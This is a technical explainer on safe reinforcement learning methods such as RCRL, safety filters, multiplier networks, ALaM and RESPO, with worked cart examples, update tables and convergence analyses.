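Energy functions can also be learned instead of designed by hand. Yang and colleagues review methods that train neural networks as barrier functions. One searches for states where the actuators are too weak to satisfy the barrier condition and trains the network to eliminate those states. Another combines the two approaches by first estimating the largest feasible set and using it to label training examples for the barrier.

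### One policy or two

Before RCRL, methods that combined reachability with a task usually kept two controllers. Ganai and colleagues describe methods from 2014 and 2018 that used a model to compute a backup controller. This controller took over from the learned task controller whenever the safety value crossed a threshold. The car-racing method from 2021 needed no model and updated each policy only in the states where that policy was in control.

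Switching can work badly if the task policy learns without regard to the backup. Suppose the cart earns reward for being near the right-hand end. The task policy accelerates towards that end until the backup takes over at the boundary of S_f. The backup drives the cart back towards the middle, and the task policy then accelerates again. A single policy trained for both goals, as in RCRL, can instead brake once and stop the cart just short of the limit.

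Switching need not reduce the return if the task policy trains with the switch in place, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. Their switch is a safety filter, which checks each proposed action before the system carries it out. A perfect filter leaves an action unchanged if the action keeps the system in S_f and otherwise substitutes one that does.

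Every policy run through a perfect filter is safe, so it cannot have a higher return than the best safe policy. The best safe policy takes only actions the filter permits, so filtering does not change its return. The best filtered policy therefore has the same return as the best safe policy. The theorem assumes that every run starts in S_f and that the filter identifies S_f exactly. A filter based on a smaller set may reduce the return, as a conservative energy function does.

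Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in two navigation tasks, with five runs per method. One filter simulated the backup policy's future trajectory at every step and accepted an action only if the car could still reach a safe stop. No violations occurred during training with this filter. The other used a learned safety value and allowed some violations, though fewer than either comparison method without a filter. Final returns matched or exceeded those of the comparison methods, which did not include RCRL. Engineers can reuse a filter to train any number of task policies as long as the dynamics and the safety constraint stay the same.

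Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, adopt RCRL's two-case problem but argue that when a single policy serves both reward and safety, the two goals can push its updates in opposite directions. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) raises the related concern that training a policy jointly with its reward and safety value functions can be unstable.

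Zhang and colleagues therefore train the task policy on reward alone, through a learned filter that corrects its actions. They compared this method with others, including RCRL, on a double integrator. It had no violations from feasible starting states and earned the highest return of the methods that stayed safe. Because the learned filter only approximates a perfect one, the equivalence with the best safe policy does not guarantee that the trained controller is safe.

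## The multiplier network and the training algorithm

RCRL places a constraint on every feasible starting state, and each constraint needs its own Lagrange multiplier. The cart's position and velocity vary continuously, so there are infinitely many constraints, and a table can't store all their multipliers. RCRL therefore trains a neural network λ(s), which takes a state and returns its multiplier, a non-negative number.

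A multiplier network only works if nearby states need similar multipliers. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, made that assumption when they trained such a network two years before Feasible Actor-Critic. They wanted to save energy while keeping reward above a minimum in every state. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk at 0.5 m/s or faster. With a single multiplier, the robot alternated during training between walking too slowly and using too much power. With a multiplier for each state, it stayed closer to the target speed and used slightly less power.

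Ma and colleagues applied the idea to safety constraints in Feasible Actor-Critic and worked out what happens at infeasible states. In two simulated navigation tasks, their limit of 10 on the cost value V_c(s) corresponded to dangerous actions on 10% of steps. Their policies exceeded that rate in 3 of 100 test episodes in one task and 8 of 100 in the other, while three methods that constrain only the average exceeded it in 47 to 77 episodes. However, their policies had a lower return than any of the three in both tasks.

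Two of the paper's theorems are in tension. The first shows that if all starting states are feasible, any policy that meets the limit at each state also meets it on average. Constraining each state therefore leaves fewer policies, and the best return cannot be higher than under a constraint on the average. The second shows that if return is concave and cost is convex, the best return with constraints on each state is at least as high. When both sets of assumptions hold, the two returns must be equal.

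### The surrogate Lagrangian

The Lagrangian of the RCRL problem is the negated objective plus one term for each constraint:

L(π, λ) = E[−V(s)·1(s ∈ S_f) + V_h(s)·1(s ∉ S_f)] + ∫ λ(s)V_h(s) ds

The integral runs over S_f ∩ S₀, the feasible starting states. An algorithm cannot compute this expression because it does not know S_f. Yu and colleagues replace it with a surrogate that needs only starting states drawn from d₀:

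L̂(π, λ) = E[−V(s) + λ(s)V_h(s)]

To get from L to L̂, we first multiply each constraint by the density d₀(s). This density is positive at every starting state, so d₀(s)V_h(s) ≤ 0 holds exactly when V_h(s) ≤ 0. The integral becomes ∫ d₀(s)λ(s)V_h(s) ds, an average that the algorithm can estimate from samples. Ma and colleagues introduced this step, and *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reused it for constraints based on a safety index. The step also changes the size of the multipliers. If the cart starts uniformly in its 10-by-10 box, the density is 0.01, so each multiplier in L̂ is 100 times its counterpart in L.

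The surrogate also drops the indicators, so it treats infeasible states like all the others. No policy can bring V_h to zero at an infeasible state, so λ(s) grows there without limit and L̂ diverges. Yu and colleagues prevent this by capping λ(s) at λ_max. Once λ(s) reaches the cap, the state contributes −V(s) + λ_max V_h(s), and the safety term dominates when λ_max is large.

The necessary size of λ_max depends on the rewards. For the infeasible cart at position 3 with speed 2, V_h is 2 under full braking and 6 under half braking. If the return from half braking were 100 higher, full braking would give the lower loss only for λ_max above 100/(6 − 2) = 25. Yu and colleagues do not list a value for λ_max among their settings.

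### What the size of the multiplier means

If training converges, complementary slackness at each state gives three cases:

| Multiplier | Safety value under the final policy | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | V_h(s) < 0 | Inside the feasible set |
| Positive and finite | V_h(s) = 0 | On the boundary |
| Grows to λ_max | V_h(s) > 0 under every policy | Outside S_f |

Ma and colleagues used their trained multiplier network to map which states were feasible. They estimated a threshold of 2 by comparing the average gradients of return and cost, and treated any multiplier above it as infinite. In one test episode, the multiplier exceeded 2 while a moving block obstructed the robot, which turned and waited. The multiplier fell to a moderate value as the robot went round a fixed obstacle, then to zero on the clear stretch to the target.

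One argument for the multiplier is that it provides information that a cost value does not. A positive violation may mean that the state is infeasible or only that the policy is still poor. The multiplier accumulates violations over many updates, so it keeps growing only where training fails to remove them. Early in training, however, the multiplier cannot distinguish the two cases either.

With a reachability constraint, the multiplier can be positive away from the edge of S_f, so the word "boundary" in the table can mislead. Suppose the cart earns the most reward at the right-hand end, and its policy always drives it there and parks it at position 5. The worst value of h is then 0 from every feasible starting state, including rest in the middle of the track, and complementary slackness allows a positive multiplier at all of these states.

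*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) applied the same three cases to simulated highway driving, with a safety index as the constraint. By the end of training, its policy failed less than half as often as one trained without constraints, but still crashed or left the road in 31% of test episodes in light traffic and 54% in dense traffic.

### Whether the surrogate solves the original problem

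Yu and colleagues state that the surrogate's best policy approaches the original problem's best policy as λ_max grows, provided each problem has a unique solution. Their proof splits the surrogate into an average over feasible starting states and an average over infeasible ones, then optimises each separately. They justify this by arguing that the policy picks an action for each state, so its decisions inside and outside S_f are independent.

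However, the values V and V_h depend on whole trajectories, and a trajectory that starts outside S_f may enter it later. Actions inside S_f then affect the return from an infeasible starting state. The surrogate includes that return, but the original problem does not.

The effect is easier to see after solving for the multiplier. For a fixed policy, L̂ is largest when λ(s) equals λ_max wherever V_h(s) is positive and zero wherever it is negative. The surrogate problem therefore amounts to

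minimise E[−V(s) + λ_max max{V_h(s), 0}] over policies

This is a fixed penalty on violations. When λ_max is very large, the best policy keeps violations as small as possible and, within that limit, maximizes the return from all starting states, including infeasible ones.

If the starting states include all of S_f, the surrogate gives a solution of the original problem despite the extra return, although the published proof does not establish this. The penalty applies at every feasible state, so the best policy never leaves S_f once inside. A single safe policy gives the highest return from every state in S_f, so the same actions are best for trajectories that start in S_f and those that enter it from outside. Strict uniqueness is rare, because many policies can share the same worst violation. For example, for a cart at rest at position 6, every policy that never moves further out has V_h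 = 1.

If the starting states do not include all of S_f, the claim can fail. Suppose training starts with equal probability in a feasible state A or an infeasible state B, where h is already 2. From B the system always moves to a third state C, where no run starts. From A the policy can move to C or stay put, which is safe and gives a return of 4. At C, a safe action gives a return of 5, and a risky one gives 20 but causes a violation of 1. Ignoring discounting, the main options are:

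| Action at A | Action at C | Return from A | Return from B | Surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to C | Safe | 5 | 5 | −5 + λ_max |
| Stay | Risky | 4 | 20 | −12 + λ_max |
| Move to C | Risky | 20 | 20 | −20 + 1.5λ_max |

The solution of the original problem is to move to C and act safely there, because only the return from A counts. For any λ_max above 16, the surrogate's solution is to stay at A and take the risk at C. The risk adds nothing to the penalty, because the trajectory from B has already had a worse violation. Raising λ_max adds the same amount to both losses, so it never corrects the surrogate's solution.

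The training algorithm avoids this particular failure because it averages over states from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, instead of over d₀. Once the system has visited C, the buffer contains C, and the multiplier there penalises the risky action directly. The algorithm therefore doesn't solve exactly the surrogate problem, since states that the system visits often get more weight.

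### One update of the four networks

RCRL trains a reward critic, a safety critic, an actor and a multiplier network. The reward critic estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The safety critic estimates Q_h(s, a), the worst value of h along the same path. In a deterministic environment, V(s) = Q(s, π(s)) and V_h(s) = Q_h(s, π(s)).

Each stored step contains a state s, an action a, a reward r, the constraint value h(s) and the next state s′. From these, the algorithm computes a target for each critic:

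y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

y_h = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), Q_h(s′, π(s′))}

The second target is the discounted one from the section on the safety value function. The four updates are then:

| Network | Loss at one state | Gradient with respect to its weights | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward critic | ½(Q(s, a) − y)² | (Q(s, a) − y) ∇Q(s, a) | Down |
| Safety critic | ½(Q_h(s, a) − y_h)² | (Q_h(s, a) − y_h) ∇Q_h(s, a) | Down |
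| Actor | −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s)Q_h(s, π(s)) | ∇ₐ[−Q(s, a) + λ(s)Q_h(s, a)] ∇π(s) | Down |
| Multiplier | λ(s)Q_h(s, π(s)) | Q_h(s, π(s)) ∇λ(s) | Up |

In the actor's row, ∇ₐ is the derivative with respect to the action, taken at a = π(s). The critics estimate how a small change in the action would affect return and safety, and ∇π(s) converts that into a change in the actor's weights. The multiplier's update has the same form as the one for a single multiplier, but it changes the weights of a network, so an update at one state also changes λ at other states.

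Suppose a cart is at position 4 with speed 1, the highest speed at which it can still stop in time. If it coasts for 0.1 time units, it reaches position 4.1 and can no longer stop before 5.1, so the safety critic should return at least 0.1 there. If it returns exactly 0.1, the target with γ = 0.99 is y_h = 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.089. Training would therefore raise an estimate of 0.02 for the current state and action. The cart has not yet violated the constraint, since h(s) = −1, and only the safety critic's value indicates the coming violation.

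Suppose that one more unit of acceleration would raise Q by 2 and Q_h by 0.1. With λ(s) = 8, the derivative of the actor's loss is −2 + 8 × 0.1 = −1.2. The update moves against the derivative, so the actor accelerates more. Because Q_h is positive, the multiplier's update raises λ(s). Once λ(s) passes 20, the derivative becomes positive and the actor starts learning to brake.

### Settings of the two versions

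Yu and colleagues built two versions of the algorithm. The off-policy version, Reachable Actor-Critic, learns in batches of 512 from a buffer of 50,000 past steps. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that encourages exploration by rewarding randomness in the policy. The policy outputs the mean and variance of a distribution over actions during training, and the tests use only the mean. All networks have two hidden layers of 256 units. The multiplier network ends in a softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), which keeps λ strictly positive.

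| Network | Learning rate, start to end | Update interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both critics | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ | Every step |
| Actor | 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | Every 4 steps |
| Multiplier | 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷ | Every 12 steps |

Multiplying each learning rate by the number of updates gives a rough measure of speed. At the start of training, the critics learn about 2,000 times as fast as the multiplier network, and the actor learns about 100 times as fast. By the end, these ratios are 120 and 30. The critics learn fastest because the actor needs them to be accurate, and the multiplier network learns slowest because it should respond only to violations that remain after the actor has adapted. The convergence proof relies on the same ordering.

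Feasible Actor-Critic used the same update intervals in its navigation tasks, but its multiplier network started with a learning rate about 80 times higher. Ma and colleagues also delayed the network's training until the cost value came close to the limit. They report that these measures made training much more stable, but still list oscillation and sensitivity to the multiplier's updates as weaknesses.

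The on-policy version, Reachable Constrained Optimization, builds on PPO, which collects new experience with the current policy before each round of updates. For each step, it records the largest h from that point to the end of the episode and trains the safety value function to predict it. This target does not depend on another estimate, but it excludes any violation after the episode's 1,000 steps. The networks are smaller, with 64 units per layer. The learning rates start at 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the actor and critics and 10⁻⁴ for the multiplier, and fall to zero.

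The published loss for this version uses advantages, which measure how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average in that state. The reward advantage appears without a minus sign, so minimising the loss as printed would lower the reward. The multiplier is also trained on the safety advantage, whose average under the current policy is zero even where V_h is large. A working implementation needs V_h itself in the multiplier's update, as in the off-policy version.

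### An example with no saddle point

The updates look for a saddle point, a policy and a multiplier function such that no other policy lowers the Lagrangian and no other multiplier raises it. A saddle point may not exist. Suppose a policy has two options in a single state:

| Action | Return | V_h | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | +0.2 | −10 + 0.2λ |
| Slow | 6 | −0.1 | −6 − 0.1λ |

Only the slow action satisfies the constraint. The two Lagrangians are equal when 0.3λ = 4, or λ ≈ 13.3. Below this value, the fast action has the lower Lagrangian, and its violation makes λ rise. Above it, the slow action does, and its margin makes λ fall.

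With a step size of 1, λ climbs from 0 and passes 13.3 after 67 updates. If the policy always switches immediately to the better action, it then repeats a cycle of one fast choice and two slow ones. λ stays between 13.3 and 13.5 and appears to have converged, but the policy keeps switching. If training stops at an arbitrary point in the cycle, the final policy is unsafe one time in three.

No pair of action and multiplier is stable. If the action is slow, the Lagrangian is largest at λ = 0, where fast is better. If the action is fast, λ rises until slow is better. The duality gap measures the size of this problem as the difference between the best achievable loss and the highest lower bound that a multiplier can give. The safe policy has a loss of −6 and the highest lower bound is −7.33, at λ ≈ 13.3, so the gap is 1.33.

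A random policy that chooses fast one time in three would close the gap, with an average return of 7.33 and an average V_h of zero. This policy satisfies a constraint on the average V_h but violates the reachability constraint in a third of runs. A large fixed penalty of λ_max on only the positive values of V_h does better, because slow then gives the lower loss whenever λ_max exceeds 20. The surrogate problem therefore has the right solution, but alternating updates do not converge to it.

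### Damping the oscillation

Multipliers can oscillate even when a saddle point exists. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a delay in the multiplier, which responds to violations only after the policy has changed and so penalises too little at first and then too much. They argue that a network makes the problem worse in two ways. An excessive multiplier at one state spreads to nearby safe states, and when the policy stops visiting a dangerous area, later updates can erase the multipliers learned there. In Bohez and colleagues' walking task, however, a single multiplier oscillated more than a network. The two comparisons used different tasks and algorithms, so they don't show which type is more stable in general.

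Zhang and colleagues' method, ALaM, makes two changes. It adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, which near the boundary is (ρ/2)F(s)², where F(s) is the constrained value and ρ sets the strength. The penalty acts as soon as a violation appears, without waiting for the multiplier. ALaM also replaces gradient ascent on the multiplier network with regression towards an explicit target:

λ_target(s) = max{λ(s) + ρF(s), 0}

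Regression gives λ(s) a target value, whereas gradient ascent only pushes the weights in a direction that raises or lowers λ(s), by an amount that depends on the network. ALaM updates the multiplier network with five gradient steps once every 200 policy updates. It raises ρ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5, whenever the overall violation is above 1/ρ.

Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM on eight simulated robot tasks with five runs each. It achieved the best overall combination of return and cost among the methods they compared, and it oscillated less than a multiplier network trained by gradient ascent, as in Feasible Actor-Critic. When they kept the quadratic penalty but replaced regression with gradient ascent, oscillation increased, so the regression step reduces oscillation beyond what the penalty does. Two existing remedies designed for single multipliers also reduced oscillation, but they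 often lowered return.

These experiments constrained the cost value V_c rather than V_h. Since V_c is never negative, a limit of zero would let the multiplier rise but never fall. Zhang and colleagues relaxed the limit to 0.1, which, with γ = 0.99, allows a single violating step if it is at least 230 steps away. Constraining V_c also made the multipliers inside an obstacle fall as the robot's speed increased, because a faster robot leaves sooner and accumulates less total cost. V_h, by contrast, does not depend on how long a violation lasts.

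Zhang and colleagues prove that ALaM converges to an optimal policy, but they assume that return is concave in the policy, that the constrained value is convex in the policy, and that the networks can represent every function exactly. The two-action example shows why convexity matters. Suppose the policy could choose any speed between slow and fast, with return and V_h changing in proportion. The best safe speed is a third of the way from slow to fast, where V_h = 0. At λ ≈ 13.3 the ordinary Lagrangian is the same for every speed, so a small error in λ moves the policy all the way to slow or fast. The quadratic penalty makes the safe speed the only minimum, and with ρ = 5 the exact updates reach it from λ = 0 in 14 rounds. With only the two original actions, the policy still switches between them at ρ = 5. Starting from λ = 0, the penalty makes slow the better choice only if ρ exceeds 200.

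Bohez and colleagues use a simpler measure against very large multipliers, which make the actor's gradients very large too. They divide the loss at each state by 1 + λ(s), so that the weights on the two goals add up to 1. This leaves the best action at each state unchanged. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) use the same division to train real robots with a method that keeps the policy close to human corrections. They take it from *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), which also learns a multiplier for each state. The division limits the size of each update, but it does not remove the switching in the two-action example, because the two Lagrangians still cross at the same λ.

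## Reachability estimation in random environments

Like RCRL, RESPO treats feasible and infeasible states differently, but it replaces both V_h and the multiplier network. Ganai and colleagues object that RCRL assumes a deterministic environment and policy, and that it may never return to safety from states outside S_f.

In a random environment, permanent safety is rarely certain. In one of RESPO's test tasks, a drone flies in a circle and the simulator adds Gaussian noise to every transition. This noise is occasionally very large, so every state carries some risk under every policy, and S_f is strictly empty. The RCRL problem would then not optimize reward in any state.

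Random policies cause less difficulty than random transitions. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) points out that the best achievable value V_h^min does not depend on the policy in use, so it also applies to random policies. This does not address random transitions, where an action has no single next state. RCRL also constrains the current policy's V_h, which depends on how that policy acts.

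### Worst violation or total violation

In RESPO, as in the 2024 survey, h is 0 at a safe state and positive at an unsafe one.

Outside S_f, RCRL minimises the worst violation. Suppose that a policy can commit either 100 violations of 0.9 in a row or a single violation of 1.0, and that it stays safe afterwards in both cases. V_h is 0.9 for the series and 1.0 for the single violation, so RCRL would choose the series. The cost value function V_c adds up the discounted violations instead. At γ = 0.99, the series has a value of

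0.9 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 57

and a single immediate violation has a value of 1. If the violations of 0.9 continued forever, V_c would rise to 90 but V_h would still be 0.9.

The cart at position 3 with speed 2 has the same problem. Full braking stops it at position 7, and its worst violation is then 2 whatever it does next. A policy that parks it there forever has the same V_h as one that drives it back onto the track. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and lasts 0.1 time units, parking has a discounted cost of 100, counted from the first violation, compared with about 44 for driving back at full acceleration, which takes about 57 unsafe steps in total.

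Ganai and colleagues trained both methods on this system, with a cost of 1 outside the safe box and 0 inside. From a safe but infeasible state, RESPO's policy drove back into the feasible set and RCRL's did not. The binary cost makes the task harder for RCRL because V_h is 1 at every infeasible state under every policy, so RCRL gives the policy no incentive even to brake. The original h would give it an incentive to brake, but still none to return to the feasible set.

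V_h is also a weak training signal because minimising it does not reward some kinds of partial progress. If a trajectory contains violations of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, removing the two smaller ones roughly halves V_c but leaves V_h at the start of the trajectory unchanged.

V_c also has drawbacks. By this measure, 100 violations of 0.9 are worse than a single violation of 50, which is the wrong order if h measures the force of a collision. V_c is also zero throughout a policy's feasible set, whereas V_h with RCRL's signed h gives the remaining margin. Some recent methods keep RCRL's choice of V_h, and *Safe Score Matching* minimises the worst violation from infeasible starting states.

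### The probability of a violation

To decide how much reward should count in each state, RESPO estimates the probability of a future violation. The reachability estimation function (REF) of a policy is

φ(s) = E[max over t ≥ 0 of 1(h(s_t) > 0)]

where E averages over the trajectories that the policy can follow from s. On a single trajectory, the maximum is 1 if a violation ever occurs and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of a violation.

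The REF satisfies the recursion

φ(s) = max{1(h(s) > 0), E[φ(s′)]}

The proof has two cases. If s is unsafe, the maximum is 1 on every trajectory, so φ(s) = 1. The right-hand side is also 1, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If s is safe, it contributes 0 to the maximum, so only the states from s′ onwards matter. Given s′, the probability of a violation among those states is φ(s′), so φ(s) = E[φ(s′)]. The right-hand side has the same value, because a probability cannot be negative.

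The corresponding recursion for the expected worst value of h fails when some possible next values lie above h(s) and others below it. With a yes-or-no signal, the current value is 0 or 1, the two ends of the range, so the next values cannot lie on both sides of it.

Even when h is non-negative, the recursion can underestimate the expected worst value. Suppose h(s) = 0.5 and the worst later value is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The expected worst value is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, but the recursion gives max{0.5, 0.5} = 0.5.

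Suppose a safe system faces a 10% risk of a violation at each of the next three steps and none afterwards. It avoids a violation with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so φ = 1 − 0.729 = 0.271. Working backwards with the recursion gives the same answer. Before the last risky step, φ is 0.1. One step earlier it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and at the start it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271.

### The discounted estimate

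Like the recursion for V_h, this one is not a contraction. During training, RESPO therefore learns a discounted version, p(s):

p(s) = max{1(h(s) > 0), γE[p(s′)]}

Ganai and colleagues note in their survey that the discounting methods of Akametalu and colleagues and of Fisac and colleagues give the same recursion when the signal is yes-or-no: 1 at an unsafe state and γE[p(s′)] at a safe one. A single observed step gives the right target on average, because the next state does not affect which term the maximum selects.

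At γ = 0.99, the discount makes little difference in the three-step example:

| Risky steps remaining | True probability φ | Discounted estimate p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 26.6% |

The difference is much larger for distant violations. If a violation is certain but 100 steps away, p = 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) prove in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* that the discounted estimate equals the expected value of γ^τ, where τ is the number of steps until the first violation. Runs without a violation contribute zero. A value of 37% can mean a violation that is certain to occur in 100 steps or a 37% risk of one at the next step, so they warn against reading the estimate as an undiscounted probability or as a safety certificate.

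They also prove that γ can be interpreted exactly here as the probability that a run continues at each step, which is not true for V_h in general. Under this interpretation, p(s) is the probability that a violation occurs before the run ends. At γ = 0.99, a run lasts about 100 steps on average.

Some kind of time limit is necessary when the risk never disappears. With a 0.1% risk of violation at every step, a violation is certain to happen eventually, so φ = 1 over an infinite future. If every state carries such a risk, φ is 1 everywhere and cannot be used to distinguish careful policies from reckless ones. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the same risk gives a 63% probability of violation, while the discounted estimate is only 9%. The discounted estimate can still be used to rank states by risk, but its size depends on γ as well as on the task.

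### The RESPO problem

Let φ*(s) be the REF of a safest policy, which Ganai and colleagues define as one that minimises V_c. The RESPO problem is:

maximise E[V(s)(1 − φ*(s)) − V_c(s)φ*(s)] over policies

subject to V_c(s) = 0 with probability 1 − φ*(s), for every starting state s

The average is over starting states drawn from d₀. The first term weights the return V(s) by the safest policy's chance of avoiding a violation, and the second weights the discounted cost by that policy's chance of a violation. In the example with three risky steps, if no policy could reduce the risk, the return would have a weight of 0.729 and the cost a weight of 0.271. RCRL uses only weights of 0 and 1.

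The constraint V_c(s) = 0 means that the policy avoids every violation with probability 1, because all costs are non-negative and their expected sum would otherwise be positive.

The phrase "with probability 1 − φ*(s)" is harder to interpret, because V_c(s) is an average and has only one value at each state. That value can be zero, as the constraint requires, only where φ*(s) = 0. If any policy had zero cost from a state, the safest policy would too, and φ*(s) would be 0 there. The training algorithm uses 1 − φ*(s) as a weight on the constraint.

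In a deterministic environment, φ*(s) is 0 at feasible states and 1 at infeasible ones. The problem then has the same form as RCRL's, with V_c in place of V_h.

The 2024 survey instead defines φ* as the lowest probability of a violation under any policy. Both definitions give φ* = 0 at the same states but can differ elsewhere. Suppose a policy must choose between one certain violation of size 1 and a 10% risk of 50 violations of size 1. The expected discounted costs are 1 and about 4, so the safest policy by the original definition takes the certain violation, and φ* = 1. The survey's definition gives φ* = 0.1. Reward would have no weight at this state under the original definition and a weight of 0.9 under the survey's.

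### Returning to the feasible set

Ganai and colleagues prove a condition under which RESPO's optimal policy returns to safety in a deterministic environment with an infinite horizon. If some policy can reach its feasible set from state s in a finite number of steps, then for every discount factor γ close enough to 1, the optimal policy also reaches its own feasible set in finite time, at the lowest possible discounted cost.

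The proof compares the cost of returning with the cost of never returning. Let H_max be the largest cost at any state and H_min the smallest non-zero cost. If a policy can return in n steps, the cost of doing so is at most

H_max(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

A trajectory that never enters the feasible set keeps meeting violations. If these are never more than w steps apart, its cost is at least

H_min γʷ/(1 − γʷ)

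As γ approaches 1, the first expression approaches nH_max, but the second grows without limit. Returning is therefore cheaper once γ is high enough.

How high γ must be depends on the costs. Suppose a robot can remain in a slightly unsafe area at a cost of 0.1 per step forever, or leave it by accepting a cost of 1 for each of 20 steps:

| γ | Discounted cost of staying | Discounted cost of leaving |
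|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 18.2 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 19.8 |

At γ = 0.99, the value RESPO uses in its experiments, staying unsafe forever gives a lower discounted sum of violations than leaving. Leaving gives the lower sum only when γ exceeds about 0.9947. With the exact V_h, RCRL would stay at any γ, because the worst violation is 0.1 for staying and 1 for leaving.

There must also be a smallest non-zero cost. If a cart approached the edge of the track from outside with violations of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, it would never become safe, yet its total cost would stay below 2. The cart's usual constraint function fails this condition because it allows arbitrarily small violations, but a cost that is always 0 or 1 meets it.

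The proof also assumes that w is finite because each gap between violations is finite. This is valid with finitely many states, since a deterministic trajectory must then start repeating itself. With infinitely many states, the gaps could keep growing, so there may be no longest gap.

The result does not cover random environments, for which Ganai and colleagues designed the method. Minimising V_c in these environments still favours ending a long series of violations, but the proof does not guarantee that the policy will return.

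### The training algorithm

RESPO trains a reward critic, a cost critic, a policy and a REF network, together with a single multiplier λ. It combines them in the Lagrangian

L = E[(−V(s) + λV_c(s))(1 − p(s)) + V_c(s)p(s)]

where p(s) stands in for the unknown φ*(s). The policy lowers L and the multiplier raises it. Where p(s) is near 0, this is the ordinary Lagrangian for a zero cost limit. Where p(s) is near 1, only the cost remains.

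Each round starts by collecting trajectories with the current policy. The algorithm then makes five updates:

| Component | Target or quantity | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward critic | Moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′) | 10⁻³ |
| Cost critic | Moves Q_c(s, a) towards h(s) + γQ_c(s′, a′) | 10⁻³ |
| Policy | Lowers −Q(s, a)(1 − p(s)) + Q_c(s, a)(λ(1 − p(s)) + p(s)) | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| REF | Moves p(s) towards max{1(h(s) > 0), γp(s′)} | 10⁻⁴ |
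| Multiplier | Raises λ in proportion to Q_c(s, a)(1 − p(s)) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Here a′ is the action the policy takes at s′. Every learning rate falls to zero during training. The REF network ends in a sigmoid, which keeps its output between 0 and 1. The published pseudocode has a minus sign in the multiplier's update, which would make λ fall when costs are high, but the convergence proof uses the correct plus sign.

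Although λ is the same everywhere, the balance between reward and cost still varies from state to state. Dividing the Lagrangian at one state by 1 − p(s), as Ganai and colleagues do in their proof, gives

−V(s) + (λ + p(s)/(1 − p(s)))V_c(s)

The expression in brackets acts as a separate multiplier for each state. RCRL learns such multipliers with its multiplier network, whereas RESPO gets the extra weight from a probability that the REF network learns directly.

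The extra weight is large only near a violation. For a certain violation at γ = 0.99, it is:

| Steps until violation | p(s) | Extra weight on cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

All four states are equally doomed, but at the last two the policy still gives considerable weight to reward unless λ is large.

### How the policy and the REF correct each other

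The RESPO problem uses the REF of a safest policy, but the algorithm can measure violations only under the policy it is training. It resolves this mismatch by iterating, hence "iterative" in the paper's title. The REF determines where the policy should pursue reward, the policy's behaviour changes the probability of a violation, and the algorithm then fits the REF to the new probability.

Ganai and colleagues explain the process for a deterministic environment by comparing each state's true status with the REF's prediction:

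| True status | Predicted status | Effect on the policy | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | Infeasible | It minimises total cost | Stays correct |
| Infeasible | Feasible | It pursues reward but cannot avoid a violation | Changes to infeasible |
| Feasible | Infeasible | It minimises total cost and learns to stay safe | Changes to feasible |
| Feasible | Feasible | It pursues reward within the constraint | Stays correct if λ is large enough |

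The cart at position 3 with speed 1 can stop in time, but an untrained policy might keep accelerating and cross the limit, so p rises. This gives cost more weight, and the policy learns to brake. Once it reliably stops before position 5 from this state, p falls towards zero. Reward then regains its weight, and the policy can learn how close to the limit it may drive.

At that point, safety depends on λ. If λ is too small, the policy may cross the limit again to gain reward, and p will rise again. A large λ prevents this by making the penalty for each violation larger than the reward it brings.

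The REF's learning rate should be lower than the policy's but higher than that of the multiplier λ. If the REF learns too fast, it reflects the mistakes of the current policy and can classify a feasible state as infeasible. A lower rate gives the policy time to become safe before the REF settles on a prediction. If the REF learns more slowly than the multiplier, λ may become very large before the REF has identified the infeasible states.

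### A multiplier that only rises

RESPO sets a limit of zero on V_c, so the update to λ, Q_c(s, a)(1 − p(s)), is never negative when the critic is accurate. Safe behaviour can therefore stop λ from rising but cannot lower it. RCRL's multipliers can fall because its signed h makes V_h negative inside the policy's feasible set.

A cost network can still incorrectly output negative values. Simsir and colleagues saw this in a different algorithm, SAC-Lag, where the actor drove the cost critic's estimate down to about −800, although the true value had to lie between 0 and 100. They fixed this by preventing the estimate from falling below zero.

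The factor 1 − p(s) slows the growth of λ at infeasible states. If V_c(s) = 50 and p(s) = 0.99, the state contributes 0.5 to the update, instead of 50 without the REF. Without this reduction, unavoidable violations would continue to raise λ, which all states share, and the policy would become too cautious even in feasible states. In a random environment, however, some risk usually remains, so λ keeps rising until it reaches its cap, λ_max, or its learning rate falls to zero.

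Ganai and colleagues derive how large the multiplier must be for any reduction in cost to take priority over any gain in return:

λ > R_max / ((1 − γ)γᵀH_ΔP_min)

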